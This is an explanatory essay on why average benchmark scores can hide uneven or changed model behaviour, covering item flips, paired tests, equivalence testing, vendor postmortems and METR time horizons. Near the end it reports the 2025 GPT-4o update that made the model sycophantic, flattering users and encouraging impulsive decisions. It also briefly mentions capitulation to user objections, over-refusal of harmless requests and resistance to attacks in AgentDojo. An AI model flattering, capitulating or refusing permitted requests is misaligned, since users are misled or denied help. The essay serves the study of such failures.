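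One remedy is to compare the models within each slice of cases, or to recalculate both totals on the same mix of cases. This works well when users or a router decided the mix, but less well when the models did. In the AgentDojo results, whether an agent completed the user's task depends partly on how it reacted to the attack, so comparing models within the completed runs does not separate resistance to attack from skill at the task.

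### When the average is the right estimate

If the next question is drawn at random from the same mix as the test, and we know nothing else about it, then the average failure rate p is the correct probability that the model will fail on it. The question falls in slice i with probability wᵢ, and the model then fails with probability pᵢ, so the chance of failure is the sum of all the wᵢpᵢ, which is p.

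Knowing the slice improves the forecast. A common score for a forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). In the medical test, forecasting a 5% chance of failure for every question gives an average squared error of 0.0475. Forecasting 50% for dose questions and 2.6% for the rest gives 0.0368, which is 22% less. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the dose questions. For the other 95% of questions, the forecast only moves from 5% to 2.6%, so a user who never asks about doses would lose little by relying on the average.

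Once we know something about the case, we have to decide which facts to use. The next question may come from a nurse who writes in Spanish and asks about a dose for a child. Each of these facts puts the question in a different slice, and each slice may have a different failure rate. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The standard advice, from Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But there may be no single narrowest class. If the model fails on 50% of dose questions and 8% of questions in Spanish, and nobody has tested dose questions in Spanish, neither tested class is narrower than the other. And if we keep adding details, we end up with a class that contains only the question we started with.

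Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that this difficulty affects several leading interpretations of probability, not just the view that probabilities are frequencies. He thinks part of it goes away if we treat all probabilities as conditional. The chance of failure given a question about doses and the chance of failure given a question in Spanish are then separate facts, and we don't need to ask which is the real chance. But he accepts that a practical problem remains, because someone still has to decide which one to act on.

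A slice figure is itself an average over a smaller class, so it also hides differences among its members. The dose questions, for example, could be split again into doses for adults and doses for children. A finer slice gives a more relevant figure but a less precise one, because it contains fewer cases, so a slice figure is not always better than the total.

### Do abilities rise and fall together?

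A second argument for summaries, unlike the first, depends on how models behave. If a model that is good at one task is usually good at others, one score will predict how well it does on many tasks, including ones nobody has tested.

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models, with at least five models in common between each pair of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories, such as maths and coding. So a benchmark's ranking typically predicts rankings in other categories nearly as well as it predicts rankings in its own.

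These correlations probably overstate how much the scores help a buyer. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any task. METR's time horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). A buyer usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other, which differ much less in general ability. Some of the correlations are also based on very few models.

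Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same question. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it measures something like general capability. A second component was on the border of statistical significance. Models rank high on it if they do well at office work and operating a computer but relatively badly at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

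One number explains half of the variation in scores, which is a lot, but half remains unexplained. Of the other components, only Claudiness was larger than those in random data, so much of the rest may be noise. The method also needs a complete table of scores, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models. This may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

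Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the common factor. Models may have one deep ability that drives performance on everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities that rise together because developers work on all of them at once to meet customer demand. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the two explanations have different implications for kinds of question that haven't been tested. If models have one deep ability, a better general score should bring better answers about drug doses, whereas if their abilities are unrelated, those answers would improve only if some developer had worked on them. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a little evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

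Even a perfect correlation would justify less than it may seem to. Consider three invented models:

| | All medical questions | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80% | 20% |
| Model D | 90% | 35% |
| Model E | 95% | 50% |

The rank correlation between the columns is 1. A buyer who knows only the overall scores and the correlation can correctly infer that Model E is the best of the three at doses, but would be badly wrong to infer that it gets 95% of doses right. Correlations across models show how well a score predicts differences between models, but not where one model fails, because a kind of question that is hard for every model lowers all their scores together and leaves the ranking unchanged.

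To estimate a model's score on dose questions from its overall score, we need dose results from other models. If Models C, D and E have all taken the dose questions, we can reasonably expect a new model that scores 92% overall to get about 40% of the doses right. Epoch AI publishes curves that make this kind of estimate for whole benchmarks, using the scores of models that have already taken each one. A summary score can therefore be very informative about a slice when someone has already tested other models on that slice.

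The evidence for a single factor is weaker for safety than for capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied item response theory to the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 items in total. The benchmarks covered compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, and truthfulness. It found that no single safety ability could summarise the results.

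*BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026 by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. Ai2 collected the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. It then fitted a version of item response theory in which a model can have several abilities and each question can depend on each ability to a different degree. Ai2 did not include information about which benchmark a question came from or what it was supposed to measure. The analysis found two main abilities, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety.

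Most benchmarks measured what their names suggest, but some did not. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and developers usually count it as a safety benchmark. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning but, ignoring the sign, at only 0.06 with safety. Ai2 gives the example of a question about a grandfather and grandson who are trying to book an Uber. To answer it, the model has to avoid an assumption about age but also keep track of who is who. A low BBQ score may therefore reflect poor reasoning rather than prejudice.

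Other benchmarks combine different kinds of questions. HarmBench includes requests for help with harmful tasks, such as writing a phishing email, and requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics. Ai2 found that the copyright requests had much less to do with safety than the rest. WildJailbreak has 2,250 items, including 250 harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often. Performance on those 250 depended more on general reasoning. They make up 11% of the benchmark, so a model could refuse all of them and still score 89%.

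The two abilities, safety and reasoning, partly reflect the choice of benchmarks, as Ai2 acknowledges. Ten of the tests were for safety and six were for reasoning. The method also has a more general weakness. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often look quite different from the results of human tests, for which statisticians developed item response theory. In a school examination, thousands of pupils may answer a few dozen questions, whereas BenchMIRT has 340 questions for every model.

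### Predicting which questions a model will fail

BenchMIRT also directly tests how well an average predicts results on single questions. Ai2 held back some of the results and tried to predict them. Predictions that assumed a model does about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark were right 70% of the time. BenchMIRT, which also uses other models' results on each question, was right 79% of the time.

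But in Ai2's tests, the plain benchmark average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at predicting how models would rank on a random set of held-back questions. This made it the better tool for choosing between models, although it was worse at finding a model's failures. The models in the study all came out by March 2025, and the margins may be different for newer ones.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to predict a model's failures by describing what each question requires. Their paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026, sets out 18 scales for demands such as attention, reasoning and domain knowledge. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary from one of the institutions involved, each question gets a level from 0 to 5 on each scale. Simple arithmetic gets a low level for quantitative reasoning, and an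 Olympiad proof gets a much higher one. The researchers then give a model an ability score on each scale, the level at which it succeeds half the time. They compare these 18 scores with a question's 18 levels to predict whether the model will fail it.

For models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, these predictions were right about 88% of the time, including on tasks new to the method. That figure means little without a baseline. If a model gets 88% of questions right, someone who predicts success every time will also be right 88% of the time. Microsoft reports that the method outperformed traditional ones, but 88% accuracy doesn't mean it finds most of the failures.

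The scales also help explain why studies disagree about whether models can reason. Benchmarks presented as tests of reasoning vary widely in what they demand, and the same model can score above 90% on the less demanding ones and below 15% on the more demanding ones. An average over reasoning benchmarks therefore depends largely on how many of each kind it includes.

Predicting failures is harder with less information about the question. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 models together with a range of *assessors*, programs that estimate a model's chance of success on a question before the model has seen it. The assessors learned from each model's results on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, then predicted its success on the rest using only a numerical representation of each question's wording.

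Most of the 492 combinations of model and assessor did little better or worse than chance, or than always predicting the model's average. The best scored about 0.7 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results were weaker still when assessors trained on MMLU-Pro predicted success on a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. People may be no better at this. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a challenge in which human forecasters barely beat random guessing at predicting GPT-4's performance.

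These results may differ from ADeLe's because the predictors had different information. A description of a question's demands is probably more useful than a representation of its wording. But the two projects used different questions, models and measures of success, so we can't tell how much of the difference the descriptions explain.

PredictaBoard also introduces a measure that is more useful than a hit rate for deciding when to rely on a model. The user sets a tolerance for errors, and the assessor filters out questions the model seems likely to get wrong. The score is the share of questions that remain when the error rate on them is within the tolerance. In the medical example, suppose a hospital will accept an error rate of 3%. The model's overall error rate is 5%, so the hospital would have to reject it based on the average alone. But if the hospital can recognise dose questions and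 send them to a pharmacist, the model makes 25 errors on the remaining 950 questions, or 2.6%, and the hospital can use it for 95% of its questions.

On MMLU-Pro, where the best model was 75% accurate, the usable share was reasonably large at a tolerance of 20%. It fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every assessor below 5%.

A model with a lower average score can be the safer choice. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other is better on average, but its failures are random. A driver can take over from the first system when it gets dark, but can't tell when to take over from the second. The first system's uneven failure rate is an advantage only because the driver knows when to expect failures, and it would be dangerous to a driver who had seen only the average.

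### HARMONY: a measure of how even an average is

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a measure they call HARMONY, which runs from 0 to 1, to find out which averages need this kind of scrutiny more than others.

To calculate it, they first sort a benchmark's questions into k clusters, putting questions together if the model spreads its probability over possible answers in a similar way. They find the model's accuracy in each cluster, and give the cluster a closeness score:

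Kᵢ = exp(−((accuracy in cluster i − overall accuracy) / b)²)

This is 1 if the cluster's accuracy equals the overall accuracy, and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The value of b depends on how far apart the clusters typically are. Multiplying Kᵢ by the cluster's share of the questions, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives each cluster a mass mᵢ. HARMONY is the entropy of these masses, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, divided by its largest possible value:

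HARMONY = −(m₁ log m₁ + … + mₖ log mₖ) / log k

On BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-14B's average was a good estimate of its accuracy in each of ten subject areas. It got 89.3% of all the questions right, and its accuracy by area ranged only from 86.1% on laws and regulations to 93.6% on fiction. It was also the best or joint best of the five Qwen3 models in every area.

Thinning out similar questions shifted accuracy on PubMedQA but not much on BoolQ. Overall accuracy is a weighted sum of the accuracies on each kind of question, and removing questions changes the weights. If a model were equally accurate on every kind, this would not affect the total. The shift on PubMedQA therefore shows that accuracy differs between kinds of question there. The stable result on BoolQ is consistent with equal accuracies, but also with differences that happened to cancel out.

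The researchers removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY (up to 50%, compared with a minimum of 5%), which could have been unfair to those benchmarks. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment and removed the same proportion of questions from every benchmark, using proportions from 10% to 50%.

HARMONY needs careful reading because it depends on both how evenly the questions are spread over the clusters and how evenly the model performs across them. If one cluster has 5% of the questions, the other has 95%, and the model is equally accurate on both, the average describes each cluster perfectly, but HARMONY is only 0.29. If the two clusters are instead equal in size, with accuracies of 90% and 50%, the average of 70% describes neither. But both are 20 points from that average, so they get the same closeness score and the same mass, and HARMONY is a perfect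 1.

Qwen3-4B has nearly the same HARMONY on college biology (0.757) and college physics (0.765), yet its accuracy ranges from 71.7% to 88.5% across areas of biology and from 11.8% to 100% across areas of physics. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend HARMONY as a supplement to results for each area, and these cases show why it can't replace them.

Averaged over the five Qwen3 models, biology has a higher HARMONY than physics (0.854 compared with 0.753), and a common factor fits its scores well. With one exception, a model with a higher overall score in biology did at least as well in every area. Physics had more exceptions. Qwen3-14B scored higher than Qwen3-4B overall (69.6% to 58.8%) but lower on electromagnetism (66.7% to 83.3%). The researchers present this as a relative strength that the total conceals, but there were only six electromagnetism questions, of which the smaller model got five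 right and the larger got four.

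## Can a stable score hide behaviour that has changed?

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before an update and 800 after it. Anyone who compares the two scores will conclude that the update made no difference, but the item-level results could look like this:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 140 | 200 |
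| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

A *flip* is an item whose outcome differs between two runs, versions or conditions. Here 60 answers flipped from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, so the outcome changed on 12% of the questions while the score stayed at 80%. If b answers turn wrong and c answers turn right, out of N, then

change in score = (c − b) / N

share of items that flipped = (b + c) / N

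The score depends only on the difference between b and c, so equal numbers cancel out, however large they are.

When a model gets the same score on a test twice, that score limits how many answers can have flipped between right and wrong. Suppose it scores 80% on 1,000 questions both times. At most 200 answers can have turned right, because only 200 were wrong to begin with, and the same number must have turned wrong to keep the score at 80%. So anywhere from 0% to 40% of the answers could have flipped. At a steady 98% the maximum is 4%, and at a steady 50% every answer could have flipped.

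### What a paired test adds

The usual way to compare two versions on the same questions is *McNemar's test*. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives a common form of it:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The formula omits questions on which both versions succeed or both fail, because they contain no information about a difference between the two. A large value means that far more flips go in one direction than in the other.

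Suppose a model's score rises from 800 to 820 out of 1,000. The result of the test depends on how many flips produced the gain:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12.0 | 0.0005 |
| 90 | 110 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if flips in both directions were equally likely. The gain in the first row is very unlikely to be luck, while the gain in the second could easily be. An analyst who has only the totals must treat the two runs as separate samples, and gets a p-value of about 0.25 in both cases. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers unpaired tests for when only overall accuracy is public.

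When few outcomes flip, evaluators use an exact version of the test that treats each flip as a coin toss. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example of 20 tasks in which a new method fixes eight failures and breaks one success. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one in nine tosses is about 0.04. If we compare only the totals, 15 and 8 successes out of 20, the p-value is about 0.05.

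A paired test can also find a consistent difference that two nearly equal rates conceal. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies when models give up an answer because a user objects. In a model with 14 billion parameters, two kinds of objection succeeded at rates less than one percentage point apart. But among the questions where only one of the two succeeded, one kind did so about three times as often as the other. (Such questions must have been rare. If both rates cover the same questions, a split that uneven with a gap under one point means they made up less than 2% of the total.)

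McNemar's test measures whether more flips go in one direction than the other, so it can't detect even a large number of flips if they are evenly split. For the 60 flips in each direction in the first table, the exact p-value is 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. An evaluator who wants to know how much behaviour has changed also has to report the share of cases that flipped.

### How many answers change when nothing has changed?

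Some flips happen without any update, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs. If its chance of being right is p each time, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for a question it gets right half the time and 18% for one it gets right nine times out of ten. On a test with 240 questions that the model gets right half the time and 760 on which the outcome never varies, two runs will produce about 120 flips, roughly 60 in each direction, as in the first table.

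*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a small example. Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in a repeat, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. Four verdicts must have changed from rejection to acceptance, and three the other way.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured this *test-retest disagreement* on a larger scale using Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two answers to a prompt is better. Yorke kept 500 prompts and both sets of answers fixed, so that only the verdicts of the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, could vary. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, tie or loss. Yorke did all the main runs on one day, with the same version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, a setting meant to minimise randomness.

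Three runs with identical instructions gave overall scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of outcomes differed between any two runs. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other. Close calls changed most, with 43.4% of exactly tied prompts getting a different outcome on a rerun, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest winners.

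Yorke then changed the judge's instructions to give priority to accuracy. The score fell by only 0.49 points, but 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the original instructions. Repeating a set-up without changing the instructions would have produced about three quarters as many differences. Repeats of the original set-up disagreed on 21.2% of prompts, and repeats of the new one on 19.3%. Subtracting the average of these two figures from 26.9% leaves 6.7 percentage points that repetition doesn't account for.

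The amount to subtract varies widely. When the judge had to give its verdict without reasoning, repeats disagreed on only 5.6% of prompts. Compared with the original set-up, 41.6% of outcomes changed, an excess of 28.2 points. In that case the change was visible in the overall score, which fell by 4.09 points as the judge declared many more ties.

The 21.2% figure is probably high, because Yorke chose two almost evenly matched models, which produces many close calls. Yorke also cites a concurrent study in which four judges changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts on reruns. But any count of flips still has to be compared with the flips that occur on reruns before it can be evidence of a change.

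### Irrelevant text and reworded questions

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, did allow for chance variation. They placed about 21,000 characters of random letter strings in front of test questions to see whether this affected the answers. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts.

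Their measure of *instability* is the average change in a question's success rate, ignoring direction. If one question goes from 80% to 60% and another from 60% to 80%, accuracy doesn't change but the instability is 20 points. Chance alone would produce some instability, so the researchers used the answers without extra text to estimate that amount and subtracted it. The table shows some of their results on MMLU-Pro, with every column after the first in percentage points.

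| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average loss on the worst-hit 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy was unchanged to one decimal place, although its success rate fell by about 20 points on a tenth of the questions. Across models, the tenth of questions that gained most and the tenth that lost most together accounted for 88.3% of the total change. Some scores did change visibly, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's on GPQA-Diamond, which rose by 8.5 points.

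The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes in success rate was 0.00, so knowing which questions the nonsense disrupts for one model doesn't help predict which it will disrupt for another. A model's uncertainty about a question helped slightly to predict how much its success rate on that question would change, but not whether the rate would rise or fall.

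The models in the main experiment used no reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 work through the MMLU-Pro questions step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its loss on the worst-hit tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. The effect is therefore probably smaller, but still present, when people use models with reasoning switched on.

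People are more likely to reword a question than to put nonsense before it. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rephrase questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They discarded versions that were nearly identical to the original or failed either of two automatic checks for a change in meaning. Human reviewers looked at about 1,250 pairs, with 92% to 98% agreement depending on the benchmark, so a few apparent flips may come from faulty rewrites.

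The researchers compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the wordings. The two accuracy scores usually differed by less than 5 points. The most striking case is Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 16.9% either way on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, although its results differed on 23.12% of the questions.

That 23% can include more than switches between right and wrong answers. On the factual benchmarks a model could decline to answer, and the mismatch rate counts a move from a wrong answer to no answer as a change. An even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.0% on SimpleQA under both methods but had a mismatch rate of 9.13%, almost all of which must have been moves of this kind.

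The results on maths questions are easier to interpret. On MATH-500, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy fell by 4.65 points and its mismatch rate was 23.26%, so about 14% of the questions went from right to wrong and 9% went the other way. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 3.50 points and its mismatch rate was 4.90%, so about 4% went from right to wrong and under 1% went the other way. The fall in GPT-4.1's accuracy therefore reflected most of the changes.

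Faghih and colleagues used settings that should make each model give the same answer every time. Yorke's reruns show that temperature zero doesn't guarantee this for models on a provider's servers, so some of the flips in the GPT models may be test-retest noise. Larger models were generally more consistent in Faghih and colleagues' study, and none of the 13 models was as recent as GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

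### Moving to a newer model

Companies that build products on a commercial model must switch to another when the vendor retires it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how such switches affect performance on individual questions. Between 30 July and 13 August 2026, they gave 900 public test items to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted an item as reliably changed only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant after allowing for the number of items tested. To check the method, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to imitate a switch between identical models. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no items were flagged as changed.

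| Move | Test | Change in score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

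GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on all three tests, so a company with varied tasks would have reason to switch to it. But some companies send nearly the same instruction thousands of times a day. If that instruction resembles one of the 8.3% of IFBench items on which GPT-5.5 did reliably worse, the higher average does not help them.

Running each model once would have been a poor way to find these items. Xu and Wu drew one answer per model for every item and compared the results with those from all 50 answers. Across the three tests and three pairs of models, including a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, the single answers produced 396 flips. Only 207 of those flips matched one of the 457 reliable changes and went in the same direction.

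The drop in IFBench score from GPT-5.5 to Sol also depends on the scoring rule. It shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.04 under a looser rule that tolerates differences in surface format. A wrong format is a real failure for a program that reads the output automatically, but a person might not notice it.

These percentages will not hold for every test. Xu and Wu picked benchmarks with many items that the models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. They rejected GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro because those had too few such items. A company whose tasks are easy for all three models should expect fewer changes.

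### Claims of "no loss of quality"

Developers often compress a finished model by storing its internal numbers with less precision so it can run on cheaper hardware. They commonly report that the loss of quality is negligible, citing a small difference in benchmark scores.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals with public item-level results. The median change in score was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of items that flipped between right and wrong was 12%. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, and some items had flipped in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, 34 answers on a 198-question test turned wrong and 34 turned right. Many of these tests were small, which makes exact ties more likely, and where a model's answers vary between runs, some of the flips will be noise.

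A small test may fail to detect a large loss, so finding no significant difference is not enough to support a claim of equivalence. Suppose a compressed model loses three correct answers and gains one on a test of 50 questions. Its score drops by 4 percentage points, but the exact McNemar p-value is 0.63, so a developer could truthfully report no significant difference.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The developer first states a tolerance, such as 2 percentage points, and may claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 2 points of zero. The developer has to choose the tolerance before seeing the results, since otherwise someone who finds a loss of 1.8 points can decide that anything under 2 is negligible. A tolerance also makes it possible to work out how large the test must be. If a share d of the items flip and the tolerance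 is m, Singh puts the number of items needed at

n = d × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

If 12% of items flip and the tolerance is 2 points, the formula gives about 1,855 items. A tolerance of 1 point requires four times as many. Singh says the number of items the formula gives is enough for an 80% chance of passing when the two models are truly equally accurate, but the chance is about 60%, because the interval can cross the tolerance in either direction. For an 80% chance, 1.282 has to replace 0.842 in the formula, which raises the requirement at a 2-point tolerance to about 2,570 items.

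Singh then audited 17 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. They came from research papers, official model pages and vendors' documentation, and one turned out not to meet the audit's criteria. None of the remaining 16 stated a tolerance in advance or came with item-level results for the tasks it was about. Ten gave no figure for the equivalence, only words such as "negligible".

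In the audit, Singh does not call any claim false and thinks several are very probably correct, but objects that the developers did not adequately justify them. Singh could not assess five of the 16 claims numerically, mostly because basic information such as the number of items was missing. Singh assessed the other 11 against a tolerance of 2 points, using flip rates from the 1,707 comparisons because none of the developers had reported their own. By the original formula, ten of the tests were large enough across the middle half of those rates. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced a compression method called GPTQ, used 1,838 items when it needed an estimated 2,010, though it would have been large enough at a slightly lower flip rate. The standard Singh applied is somewhat lenient, and the developers had not set a tolerance of their own.

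Even a successful equivalence test shows only that the scores are close. Singh compressed the model Qwen2.5-7B with two different methods, and the compressed models scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 mathematics problems. On 17.66% of the problems, one model was right and the other wrong. A test with enough items might well find the two equivalent to within 2 points, but that would not make them interchangeable. Singh therefore recommends publishing the share of items that flip between right and wrong alongside the change in score.

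### Faults that affect only some requests

Once a model is in public use, a fault may affect only requests that reach certain servers, and only for a few days. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when an error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at only 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

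The share affected also depends on whether we count requests or people. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who makes 50 requests has about a one in three chance of being affected. But the errors were not random. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

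Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. If they failed 20 percentage points more often than usual, the overall failure rate, calculated as the weighted sum, would have risen by 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. An average over all traffic could easily have hidden the first rise, but probably not the second.

Averaging was only part of the problem. Anthropic said that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. It also said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch faults like this one, which suggests that its existing tests did not adequately cover the route that real requests took.

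The other two faults date from late August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The tests seem to have had a gap here, since Anthropic later added a check for unexpected characters. The third fault was a bug in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips, which sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs, so noise probably did hide this fault.

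Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three more problems. They affected Claude Code and two related products but not the service through which other companies use the models.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Where it had an effect | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default level of reasoning | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default | Slightly lower quality and much shorter waits |
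| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle | Nothing |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Coding tasks | Nothing at first, then a 3% drop on one evaluation in a broader set |

Anthropic does not report what share of traffic these changes affected. It says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because each change affected different requests at different times.

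Only the first change could be a case of averaging. The tests detected a small loss, and Anthropic accepted it in exchange for speed. The loss may have been larger on difficult tasks, which would explain why users complained, but Anthropic published no breakdown. The second fault went undetected because it arose only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. The third went undetected because the original set of tests was too narrow. More detailed results from the same tests would not have revealed either fault.

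OpenAI had a clearer failure of coverage in 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model *sycophantic*: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

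OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good. In a trial, the ratings and usage of a small number of users given the new version also looked good compared with those of other users. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

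Breaking down the evaluation scores would not have exposed the sycophancy, because none of the items tested for it. The user ratings may have made the update look better, since OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The company has since begun adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

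## Does a score hold at every task length and confidence level?

METR, a research non-profit, tests what AI systems can do without help and reports the result as a length of time. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested.

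The horizon is one point on a curve that METR fits to results at all task lengths, so the model may have failed some tasks shorter than an hour and completed some much longer ones.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second (for example, picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password) and the longest take around 30 hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, covering most of the tasks and taking 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Where METR had no usable human time, researchers estimated the length.

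Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. The last step fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the formula gives 50% for any β. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

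For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the 80% horizon was around 15 minutes, about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which implies that β was close to 1. The formula then reduces to h/(h + t), and it is easy to work out what the curve predicts:

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 85 minutes | 41% |
| 2 hours 50 minutes | 26% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

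### One horizon and several lengths

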